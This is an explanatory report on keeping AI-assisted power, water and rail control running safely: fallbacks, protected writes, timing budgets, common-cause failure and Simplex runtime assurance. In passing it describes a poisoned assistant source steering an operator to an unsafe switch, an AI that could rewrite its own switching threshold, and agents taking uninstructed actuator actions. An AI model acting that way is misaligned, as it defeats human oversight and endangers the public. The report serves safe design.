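# Fail-Operational Behaviour and Protected Control-State Writes in AI-Assisted Critical Infrastructure

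## Control systems, control state and the meaning of fail-operational

Power grids, water works and railways run on industrial computers that measure a physical process and act on it, often many times a second. Engineers call these computers, together with the instruments and networks around them, operational technology (OT). Some of this equipment now uses AI to forecast demand or spot failing pumps, to recommend actions to operators, or to change the plant's settings directly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes US infrastructure sectors as increasingly reliant on AI for their core operations. It contrasts a failed model at a bank, which may send someone a needless fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which can cut off power or water.

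The safety of such systems depends largely on fail-operational behaviour and protected writes. A fail-operational system keeps delivering a defined minimum service after a fault, without first shutting down. The term is established in engineering, though engineers disagree about its exact meaning. A protected write is a change to a plant's stored settings, modes or programs that takes effect only after passing checks outside the control of whoever proposed it. This term covers a range of practices, from key switches on controllers to software that screens every command, and does not come from a standard.

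### From the controller to the control room

The programmable logic controller (PLC) carries out most of the control in these systems. It is a ruggedised computer that General Motors commissioned in 1968 to replace hard-wired relays. Engineers had to rewire relays to change what a machine did, but they can reprogram a PLC by changing its memory, which is quicker but also easier to do wrongly or from a distance.

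A PLC repeats one short cycle for as long as it runs. It reads its inputs, works through its program once and sets its outputs, typically within some tens of milliseconds. Suppose a PLC at a pumping station has to hold a water main at 5.0 bar and the pressure is 4.6. If the sensor sends 0 to 10 volts for 0 to 10 bar, the PLC receives 4.6 volts and turns them into a whole number on a scale up to 32,767, here 15,073. The program converts that number back into bar and subtracts it from the target value, the setpoint, which leaves an error *e* of 0.4 bar. It then computes a pump speed *u* from a rule such as

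u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt

where Kp sets how strongly the pump reacts to the present error and Ki how strongly it reacts to an error that has lasted. With Kp at 20 percentage points of speed per bar, the first term contributes 8 points, and the second keeps growing until the error is gone. The PLC passes the result to the pump's drive and starts again.

If someone overwrites the stored setpoint of 5.0 bar with 9.0, the error on the next cycle is 4.4 bar, the first term jumps to 88 points and the pump speeds up sharply. The loop is still working as designed, but towards the wrong setpoint, so a monitor that looks for broken parts may not detect a problem.

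A supervisory system oversees the PLCs. It is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is spread over a region, as with substations, pipelines or track. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a control centre that polls its field devices at intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, displays the readings to operators and sends back new setpoints. In a railway, a similar system polls trains, signals and traction power, and can stop a train from entering a flooded or occupied section. Many field devices are also programmed to act without instructions from the centre. The pumping station described above could keep holding 5.0 bar if the line to the control room were cut.

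Control loops are often nested, with one loop calculating the setpoint for another. Machines therefore wrote setpoints long before AI, but they used fixed formulas that an engineer could work through in advance.

Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Operators call this "tripping" the plant. According to NIST, designers traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a failure in the control system could not disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. Safety instrumented systems are most common in chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. On a power grid, protective relays do a comparable job by disconnecting a faulty line. Both protect people and equipment by stopping or disconnecting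 something, but neither keeps the service running.

### AI that reads, AI that advises and AI that writes

Engineers commonly map these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from field devices (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies across seven countries, gives examples of AI at each level of the model.

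| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying the data that train models or reveal deviations |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
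| 3, site-wide supervisory | Data archives, production management | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data together |

In this picture, predictive machine learning works at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs) stay in the business layers, where they may use data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners add that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

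Ten months later, *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reported an exception. LLM agents changed setpoints on a working air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which a PLC controls and several research groups use daily. Every command went through a software layer outside the agent, and the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. This is a small number of runs on a test plant that no city depends on. The result shows that an LLM can successfully write setpoints at the lower levels, but not how often it would do harm there.

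A level number is a poor guide to what an AI can do to a plant. Whether the AI reads data, gives advice or writes control state matters more.

Reading AI takes data from the plant and returns a forecast, an alarm or a diagnosis. It changes nothing directly, but people may act on its errors. Before their live runs, Joo and Kim gave four models nine tasks built from the plant's records, including one with a humidity reading whose label suggested the wrong location. When given a written description of that plant, the agents avoided the most tempting misjudgment about 20 percentage points more often. Without the description, they more often misread data they had been given.

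Advisory AI proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision support that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an earlier research design and shows the steps. When a monitor predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, an AI agent searches for sequences of switching actions that would relieve the line. The operator confirms the best candidate, the grid carries it out, and the monitor takes in the new state. The researchers had originally trained this agent for fully autonomous control, so the same model could either advise or write control state, depending on the system they built around it.

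AI with write access sends commands to the control system itself. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) classifies such systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, each action needs explicit approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. With the human out of the loop, it acts within preset safety limits without routine human involvement. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

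An AI assistant without write permission can still lead to an unsafe change in control state. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching or diagnostic action that looks consistent with procedure. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it, which may result in altered protection settings. A safeguard that applies only to commands from AI accounts would miss this command because it arrives under the operator's name. This is a good reason to apply the checks to the write itself, whoever sends it.

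### What a write can change

Control state means the stored values that determine what a plant does next. These values differ in reach, meaning how much of the plant's later behaviour a single change can alter.

Changing a setpoint has the narrowest effect. Raising a water district's target pressure moves one loop to a new value, and the loop keeps measuring and correcting. A change of mode determines whether a loop runs at all. If a rail control centre switches a junction from automatic to manual route-setting, trains wait there until a signaller sets each route by hand. A device command bypasses the loop and acts directly on the equipment. For example, an order to open a circuit breaker at a substation can cut power to a line in a fraction of a second.

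Protection settings are harder to monitor, because a bad one may have no effect for months. For example, a relay might be set to disconnect a power line when the current exceeds 600 amperes. If the threshold is lowered to 450, the relay will disconnect a healthy line under an ordinary evening load of 500. If it is raised to 2,000, the line will work normally, but the relay will not disconnect it when a fault draws 1,500 amperes.

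The controller program has the widest effect of any control state, because it determines what all the other values mean. Someone who rewrites the program that controls chlorine dosing at a treatment works can make it ignore its setpoint, or remove the rule that stops dosing when the flow stops. LLM tools are starting to appear in controller programming too. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an agent for PLC programming that takes account of the particular plant.

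This order is based on reach, so it doesn't always match the order of danger. For example, a bad setpoint at a city's main pumping station could hurt more people than a bad program in a drainage pit.

Some protection for these writes is decades old and unrelated to AI. Many PLCs have a physical key that software cannot turn, and NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming the controller. For AI, the nearest named idea is probably "bounded deployment", which Thapa and colleagues define as deliberately limiting a system's authority, connections and potential damage through narrow permissions, human approval and a way to roll changes back. Bounded deployment covers more than writes, but protected writes are a large part of it.

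### Stopping safely and carrying on

A lift that detects a fault can apply its brake and stay where it is, which inconveniences the passengers but doesn't harm them. This is fail-safe behaviour, in which a system reaches a harmless state after a fault, usually by stopping.

A power grid cannot easily reach such a state. Generation and consumption have to match from moment to moment, and if frequency control stops, any mismatch pushes the frequency away from its normal value until relays start disconnecting generators or customers. Water systems can tolerate a longer interruption because tanks hold a reserve, but a main that loses pressure can draw in dirty water through leaks, and fire hydrants run dry. NIST says that unexpected outages of continuous processes are unacceptable, and that operators often have to schedule even planned outages days or weeks ahead. Railways are an intermediate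 case, because stopping one train is normally safe for that train, but stopping all of them leaves passengers in tunnels and a city without transport.

Systems of this sort have to be fail-operational, and at this point the definitions diverge. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature on cars and neighbouring fields and found no established normative definitions. They proposed their own. For a given combination of faults *f*, let o(f) be 1 if the system is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. Let p_a be the performance still available and p_nom the performance of the fault-free system. Then the system is

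- fail-operational if o(f) = 1 and p_a ≥ p_nom
- fail-degraded if o(f) = 1 and p_a < p_nom
- fail-safe if o(f) = 0
- fail-unsafe if o(f) = −1

*System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) also reserves "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full function, though it allows that degraded operation can form part of a fail-operational concept. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues quote, requires only that a fail-operational application provide "a minimal level of service" after a failure. In the notation above, that replaces p_nom with a lower figure, p_min.

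A pumping station that normally delivers 100 litres a second with two pumps is fail-operational by any definition if, when one pump fails, the other can deliver the full 100 by itself. If the other can deliver only 60, Stolte and colleagues would call the station fail-degraded, while Kopetz would still call it fail-operational provided the town can manage on, say, 50. Kopetz's definition is more useful for public utilities, because few of them could afford to keep full performance through every fault, and their customers need a minimum level of service. That minimum has to be stated as a number, because otherwise almost any output could be called "minimum service".

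A degraded mode is a planned way of running with reduced performance or authority after a fault. NIST describes a sequence from normal operation under full automation, through emergency operation with more work for the operators, to manual operation with no automation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) likewise requires AI control to be able to fall back to lower levels of automation when faults occur.

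Two details in the taxonomy matter a good deal for AI. First, a label such as "fail-operational" holds only for stated faults. The station with its spare pump survives a pump failure but may not survive a power cut. Second, a part can be fail-safe while the whole system is fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues show this with a car that has two steering motors. When one fails, it stops producing torque, which is fail-safe for the motor, and the car can still steer if the other motor can supply the torque. An AI controller that stops sending commands when it detects its own fault is like the failed motor. This is harmless if a conventional controller is ready to take over, but otherwise the water main or the grid is left without control.

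The two properties can also conflict. Refusing every write preserves the control state, which is a sound response to a misbehaving AI when the existing settings still suit the plant, as they might on a quiet night. But if a power line trips on a hot afternoon and a neighbouring line takes the extra load, those same settings will overload the second line unless someone opens a breaker or changes a generator's output within minutes. If a safeguard blocks that command, the settings are preserved but the second line is lost. The switching agent of 2023 starts searching for actions in this situation, so its proposals arrive when a wrong command and a blocked one both do the most harm. A utility that wants both properties has to work out beforehand which writes its minimum service depends on, and keep a way to make them without going through the AI.

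## What fail-operational design requires

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 contains the most direct written requirements for keeping a service running when its AI fails. The agencies ask operators to give every AI-enabled process a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for switching away from the AI, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for its outputs. The plant's existing safety and incident procedures should also cover the AI's failure states, including how to bypass or replace it.

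The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because an AI may be too slow for the process it controls. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene. Some of their minor recommendations also matter for fallback. They say operators should control when a product's AI features are on or off, and ask the vendor whether the product can run without continuous internet access. A pump controller that needs the vendor's cloud to leave AI mode could be stuck in that mode during an outage.

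The guidance is not binding, and it gives no figures for how quickly a fallback should take over or how long it should last. The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### Binding law and voluntary standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, but the duties relevant here have not started. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI used as a safety component inside a regulated product, such as a machine,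 has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A utility that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

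These articles regulate the AI system, not the service that depends on it. A vendor could satisfy the stop-button rule with a grid controller that halts cleanly, even if the utility has nothing ready to take over. The grid would not be fail-operational, even though the AI was fail-safe. Other EU laws require operators of critical services to plan for continuity, but not specifically for AI failures.

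The Act also leaves unclear which AI controllers it covers. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component to include anything whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover an AI that runs a city's pumps. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the legal text, describes safety components in infrastructure as protective systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, an AI that controls water pressure may not be high-risk, even though one that monitors it is. Railways are another gap, because the Act's list of infrastructure uses includes road traffic but not rail, and AI in railway equipment mostly falls under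 separate EU rail rules.

Engineers who build safety systems rely more on IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. It is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract makes it compulsory. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If a function is needed no more than once a year, SIL 2 allows it to fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed, and SIL 3 between 0.01% and 0.1%.

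The 2010 edition gives little guidance on AI. In a table of software techniques, it marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, though a developer can still use the technique if they justify it in detail. The same table recommends graceful degradation, more strongly at SIL 3 and 4.

A larger obstacle is gathering enough evidence that a function is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 0.1% of demands, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive realistic trials without a failure, and may have to start again after an update to the AI. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) explain that one change to a model's parameters can alter its behaviour under many operating conditions, including ones that engineers had already tested. Freezing the parameters avoids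 this, but they add that it does not establish compliance by itself, because IEC 61508 covers the whole life cycle of a safety system.

Few utilities would put an AI inside a safety function today, so a more practical concern is AI outside the function that still affects it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, recognises this as a separate kind of use. Suppose a safety trip on a water main fails 1% of the times the pressure gets too high. If that happens once in ten years under conventional control, the trip fails to protect the main about once in 1,000 years. If an AI controller pushes the pressure that high once a year, the trip fails about once in 100 years, even though the trip itself has not changed. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have since worked on a specification, TS 22440, that is meant to provide them.

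US agencies published several relevant documents in 2026, all of them voluntary or unfinished. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would write a profile of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, meant to address deterministic behaviour (the same inputs always giving the same outputs), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. As of early December, NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft of the profile. NIST also released a draft revision of its general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) and took comments on it until 30 November. The revision adds material on water systems, freight rail and protecting system management functions, but the agency's announcement doesn't mention AI.

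In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, whose title uses the US government's new name for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, such as unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators. They recommend ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A utility could use this advice, but none of the ten practices covers keeping a physical process running after the agent stops. Separate guidance on AI agents from NSA and its partners recommends introducing them incrementally,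 with rigorous monitoring and human oversight, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*.

As of December 2026, utilities have plenty of advice to build a fallback for their AI, but little binding law specifically requires one, and almost nothing specifies how well it must perform. Engineers have to work out the performance figures from the process being controlled.

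### Defining the service and handling the fault

A good way to design for failure is to follow a fault as it would unfold. The designer defines the minimum service, then works out how to detect the fault, contain it, transfer control, run in a degraded mode and return to normal.

A definition of minimum service needs an amount, a duration and a list of faults. For the two-pump station described earlier, it could be at least 50 litres a second, at no less than 2 bar at the town's hospital, for 24 hours after the loss of the AI, its server or its data link. A power cut would need a separate definition. The minimum service also determines which writes the fallback must be able to make. At this station, the fallback has to start and stop the pumps and change the pressure setpoint, but it probably doesn't have to minimise the electricity bill.

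How to detect a failure depends on how the AI fails. The easiest failure to detect is silence, which a watchdog, a simple timer outside the AI, can catch. For example, the AI could send a signal every second, and the watchdog could raise an alarm after three missed signals. This would catch a crashed server in about three seconds but would miss an AI that keeps sending signals along with bad commands.

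To catch bad commands, a monitor needs an estimate of what the plant should be doing. Spotorno and colleagues propose HYDRA, a design that uses several small models, each valid only for stated operating conditions. A monitor tracks how far the predictions are from the measurements, how long the discrepancy lasts, and how uncertain the system is about which model applies. If none of the models fits, the system can hand over to a fallback. HYDRA is a reference design that still needs empirical validation. In any monitor of this kind, a broken sensor or an ordinary disturbance can cause a large prediction error as easily as a bad model can, so the error alone doesn't identify the cause.

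Waiting for an error to persist reduces false alarms but delays the response. Suppose a monitor checks the plant once a second and wrongly detects a problem in 1% of its checks. If it acts on every detection, it will raise 864 false alarms a day. If it waits for three in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise about one every 12 days but respond two seconds later. Real sensor noise tends to come in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

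Even one false alarm every 12 days may be too many. At that rate, the monitor raises about 30 false alarms a year. If the AI fails twice a year and the monitor catches both failures, only about 6% of its alarms will be genuine. After a few months, operators may well start ignoring the monitor or turn it off. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

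Once the monitor has detected a fault, the first job is to stop it spreading. The plant should stop accepting the AI's commands, but that doesn't undo what the AI has already written. Many controllers keep the last setpoint they received, which is fine if the AI set 5.0 bar before it crashed but dangerous if it set 9.0. One solution is to give each AI setpoint an expiry time, such as 15 minutes, after which the controller returns to a value an engineer chose in advance. Fifteen minutes at 9.0 bar could still burst a pipe, so the controller also needs fixed limits that the AI cannot change. The agencies' advice to maintain a "known good state" serves a similar purpose, because operators can then restore that state.

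Containment is easier if the AI has few connections. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting access to the plant's network. That works well for forecasts and advice, but an AI that writes control state needs a path back into that network, and containment then depends on the protection on that path.

Transferring control can disturb the plant even when both controllers work correctly. In the pump rule given earlier, the first term is zero when the pressure is on target, so the pump speed comes entirely from the second term, which accumulates past errors. Suppose the AI has been running the pumps at 60% and a conventional controller takes over with nothing accumulated. Its first command will be 0%, so the pumps will stop and the pressure will fall until the second term has built up again. To prevent this, engineers make the standby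 controller follow the actual pump speed, so that it starts from 60%. The transfer also needs a rule for when to switch that works even when the AI's report of its own health is wrong.

### How much time the process allows

Each of these steps takes time, and the plant keeps changing while they happen. A fallback works only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_transfer + t_act < t_tolerate

where t_act is the time that the equipment needs to respond and t_tolerate is the time from the fault until the process crosses a limit. IEC 61508 has a similar quantity, the process safety time. The clock starts at the fault and not at the alarm, and the left-hand side should use worst-case times. A fallback that usually takes 10 minutes but sometimes takes 40 doesn't meet a 30-minute limit.

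Consider a town tank that holds 150 m³ of water above its low limit. The town draws 300 m³ an hour, and a fault in the AI controller has stopped the pumps, so nothing is flowing in. The utility has

t_tolerate = 150 m³ ÷ 300 m³/h = 0.5 h = 30 minutes

This is probably enough if an operator can restart the pumps from the control room, but it may not be if a crew has to drive to the station. With the times in the table below, the crew would need 37 minutes, and the tank would have to hold 185 m³ above its limit to last that long.

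The reserve also depends on what the AI was doing before it failed. An AI that tries to reduce the electricity bill may let the tank run down during the day and refill it at night, when power is cheaper. If this leaves only 50 m³ above the low limit in the early evening, the utility has 10 minutes instead of 30, and even a restart from the control room comes too late. The AI has worked as intended, but it has drawn down the reserve that its fallback relies on. The utility should therefore set a minimum tank level that the AI cannot lower, and calculate it from the time the fallback needs.

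A power grid allows much less time. Its reserve is the energy in the rotating parts of its generators, which engineers express as an inertia constant H, the stored energy divided by the generators' rated power S. With H of 4 seconds and S of 50 GVA, a grid stores 200 gigajoules. When a power station producing 1 GW disconnects, customers keep drawing that power, and it comes out of the rotating machines, which slow down. The frequency starts to fall at

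df/dt = −ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S) = −(1 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 50) = −0.125 Hz per second

where ΔP is the lost power in GW and f₀ is the normal frequency of 50 Hz. If nothing responds, the grid loses 1 Hz in 8 seconds. The stored energy gives the same answer. It varies with the square of the speed, so a 2% fall in frequency releases about 4% of it, which is 8 gigajoules, or 1 GW for 8 seconds.

A fall of 1 Hz is serious because relays in continental Europe begin to cut off customers at 49.0 Hz to save the rest of the grid. Some loads use less power as the frequency drops, which slows the fall slightly. But solar panels and most wind turbines contribute little or no inertia of this kind. If they replaced half of the rotating generation and H fell to 2 seconds, the grid would reach 49.0 Hz in 4 seconds.

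The times for each step in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Tank, restart from control room | Tank, crew drives out | Grid, command from control room | Grid, batteries respond on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 min | 5 min | 5 s | 0.2 s |
| Decide | 5 min | 5 min | 2 s | 0.1 s |
| Transfer | 1 min | 25 min | 1 s | 0 s |
| Act | 2 min | 2 min | 3 s | 0.7 s |
| Total | 13 min | 37 min | 11 s | 1 s |
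| Time available | 30 min | 30 min | 8 s | 8 s |
| In time? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

On the grid, if a control room polls its equipment every 5 seconds, more than half of the available time may pass before anyone knows about the fault. The batteries succeed because they measure the frequency themselves and are already in control when the power station disconnects, so control doesn't have to be transferred. In this example, they would need to supply the whole missing gigawatt, and the frequency would fall by little more than a tenth of a hertz before they did.

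For this reason, the first response to a lost generator should not depend on an AI in the control room or its human supervisor. The AI can still help with slower decisions, such as how much reserve to buy for tomorrow. But these have a time limit too, because if the AI buys too little reserve, nobody may notice until a generator fails and there are only seconds left to respond.

### Running degraded and returning to normal

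A fallback can start within the time limit and still fail to meet demand. Suppose the operator of the town tank restarts the station after 13 minutes, but the conventional controller can bring back only one of its two pumps. By then the tank has lost 65 m³ and has 85 m³ left above its limit. One pump delivers 60 litres a second, or 216 m³ an hour, while the town still draws 300 m³ an hour, so the tank keeps losing 84 m³ an hour and reaches its limit in about an hour.

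The station meets its minimum of 50 litres a second throughout, but the town will still run short of water unless the utility uses that hour to reduce demand, for example by lowering the pressure in the network or asking large users to stop. If demand falls to 216 m³ an hour, the station can meet it for as long as the pump lasts. A degraded mode therefore has to include measures to reduce demand to match the lower supply, and the people responsible need the authority to take them.

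If the fallback is manual operation, its limit may be the people who run it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports that only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. A utility that can't do this couldn't honestly promise a week of minimum service by hand. AI could reduce the figure further. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour in infrastructure, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time. A conventional controller may also become unreliable if nobody maintains it because the AI does its job every day. Both kinds of fallback need regular use, for example one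 shift a month without the AI.

Returning to normal is also a transfer of control, and operators may be tempted to do it too early. A restarted AI may appear to work only because the conditions that caused the fault have passed. If they return, control may switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback, disturbing the plant each time. For AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend verifying and strengthening containment before activity resumes, and a utility could apply the same rule to a controller. The utility should find the cause of the fault, or at least reproduce the fault, and then run the AI without write access while engineers compare its proposals with the fallback's actions. If the vendor has changed the model in the meantime, some earlier test results may no longer apply.

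The plant also has to recover before the AI takes over again, and the tank level is a better test of readiness than the time since the fault. If the tank holds only 20 m³ above its low limit at the handover, a second failure would leave 4 minutes before the level reached that limit. With both pumps running and demand at 300 m³ an hour, the tank gains 60 m³ an hour, so rebuilding the full 150 m³ from the low limit takes two and a half hours.

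### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Fail-operational design assumes that the fallback works when the AI doesn't. Suppose the AI channel and the fallback channel are each unavailable 1% of the time, including any time they give wrong commands. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). That is less than an hour a year, compared with almost 88 hours for one channel alone.

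Failures are rarely fully independent. Two channels may share a power supply, a sensor or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. This is common-cause failure, and the simplest way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a shared cause that disables both channels at once. If q is the unavailability of one channel, the chance of finding both unavailable is

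Q = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. The independent part is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. Together they make roughly 0.11%, about 11 times the 0.01% for fully independent channels.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no working channel | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 88 |
| Two channels, independent | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 |
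| Three channels, β = 10% | 0.100% | 8.8 |
| Two channels, β = 2% | 0.030% | 2.6 |

If β stays at 10%, a third channel saves less than an hour of downtime a year, because it does nothing about the causes of failure that the channels share. Reducing β to 2% with only two channels saves almost seven hours. A utility with money for one improvement should usually make its two channels more different rather than add a third.

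The model is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling all the channels, and its results depend on a value of β that engineers mostly have to estimate. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating β, with questions about separation, diversity and maintenance. It gives values of about 0.5% to 5% for logic equipment and 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators. Those ranges come from conventional hardware, and there is no good reason to apply them to a pair of AI models.

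Two copies of the same model are a particularly bad case. If one server crashes, the other can continue. But if the model has learned something false about how the plant behaves at low temperatures, both copies will make the same mistake on a cold night. Suppose server faults account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% unavailability and errors in the model for the other 0.4. Running two copies on separate servers reduces the first part to 0.006 × 0.006, which is less than 0.004%, but leaves the second at 0.4%. The total falls from 1% to about 0.4%, or 35 hours a year. If the two channels failed independently, it would be less than one hour a year.

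A gap in the training data or a false sensor reading pushes copies of an LLM towards the same error, and their agreement then gives operators false confidence. The copies can look independent because developers usually build some randomness into how LLMs produce text, so they may answer the same question differently. If a plant follows the majority of three channels, two copies of one AI model that make the same error will outvote a conventional controller that is right.

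Using two different models should help, though probably less than one would hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written separately by different people from the same specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. AI models from different companies may have more in common than those programmers did, since they often learn from overlapping data with similar methods.

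Channels can share more than a model. Spotorno and colleagues call for common-cause analysis of the sensors, data processing, hardware, training data and tools in their own design, because dividing it into separate small models doesn't make the parts independent. In the water example, an AI and a conventional controller work very differently, but both may run the pumps too fast if they read the same faulty pressure sensor. A fallback with its own sensor avoids this.

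Some shared causes of failure lie outside the plant. AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, so AI and infrastructure depend on each other, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a town and to the data centre that hosts its water utility's AI. The utility loses the AI just when its pumps most need attention. A fallback in the same data centre, or one that relies on the same telephone mast, would fail with it. A plain controller at the pumping station, with its own battery and a pressure sensor that the AI doesn't use, is much more likely to keep working.

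## Switching from an AI controller to a verified backup

A plain controller at the pumping station helps only if it takes over while there is still time to act. The Simplex architecture is a way to make that transfer early enough. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and researchers now apply it to controllers that contain neural networks. Simplex belongs to a family of methods called runtime assurance, in which a simple component supervises a complex one while the plant is running.

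A Simplex design has an advanced controller, a backup and a decision module. The advanced controller, here an AI, performs better than the backup, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup is verified, which in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) means that it has no errors of logic or implementation. The decision module reads the plant's state and selects which controller runs the equipment. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

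Every control cycle follows the same steps:

1. The sensors measure the plant, and the AI proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where that command could take the plant before the next check.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the command goes to the equipment.
4. If not, the backup takes over and keeps control until the plant is well away from its limits.

The main advantage of Simplex is that nobody has to prove anything about the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for systems that include large language models, because formal verification scales poorly to models of that size. The proof covers only the backup and the decision module, so the AI must be unable to alter either. If it could rewrite the switching threshold, for example, it could prevent the switch to the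 backup.

### The recoverable set

A plant can still be within its limits when it is too late for the backup to keep it there. For example, a tank that overflows at 400 cm has not yet overflowed at 399 cm, but a valve that takes minutes to close can't prevent the spill. Simplex therefore relies on the recoverable set, R, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that this set allows for the physical system's inertia, so that the backup has time to work.

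Let x be the plant's current state, u the AI's proposed command and T the time until the next check. Reach(x, u, T) is the set of all states the plant could be in at that check, including the worst case. The AI may keep control only if

Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

and the plant cannot break a limit on the way there. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, show that a plant that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe.

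Suppose the tank's level rises by at most 2 cm a minute, the decision module checks it every minute, and the backup needs 3 minutes to shut the inlet valve. In the worst case, water enters at the full rate until the valve is shut, which adds 6 cm. With the valve open, the recoverable levels are therefore those below 394 cm. The level can rise another 2 cm before the next check, so the module has to switch at

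400 − 2 × (3 + 1) = 392 cm

If the module reads 391.9 cm, the AI keeps control. A minute later, the level could be 393.9 cm. The module then switches to the backup, and the water reaches 399.9 cm by the time the valve closes. If the threshold were 394 cm, the AI would still be in control at 393.9 cm. The next reading could be 395.9 cm, and the water would be on course for 401.9 cm.

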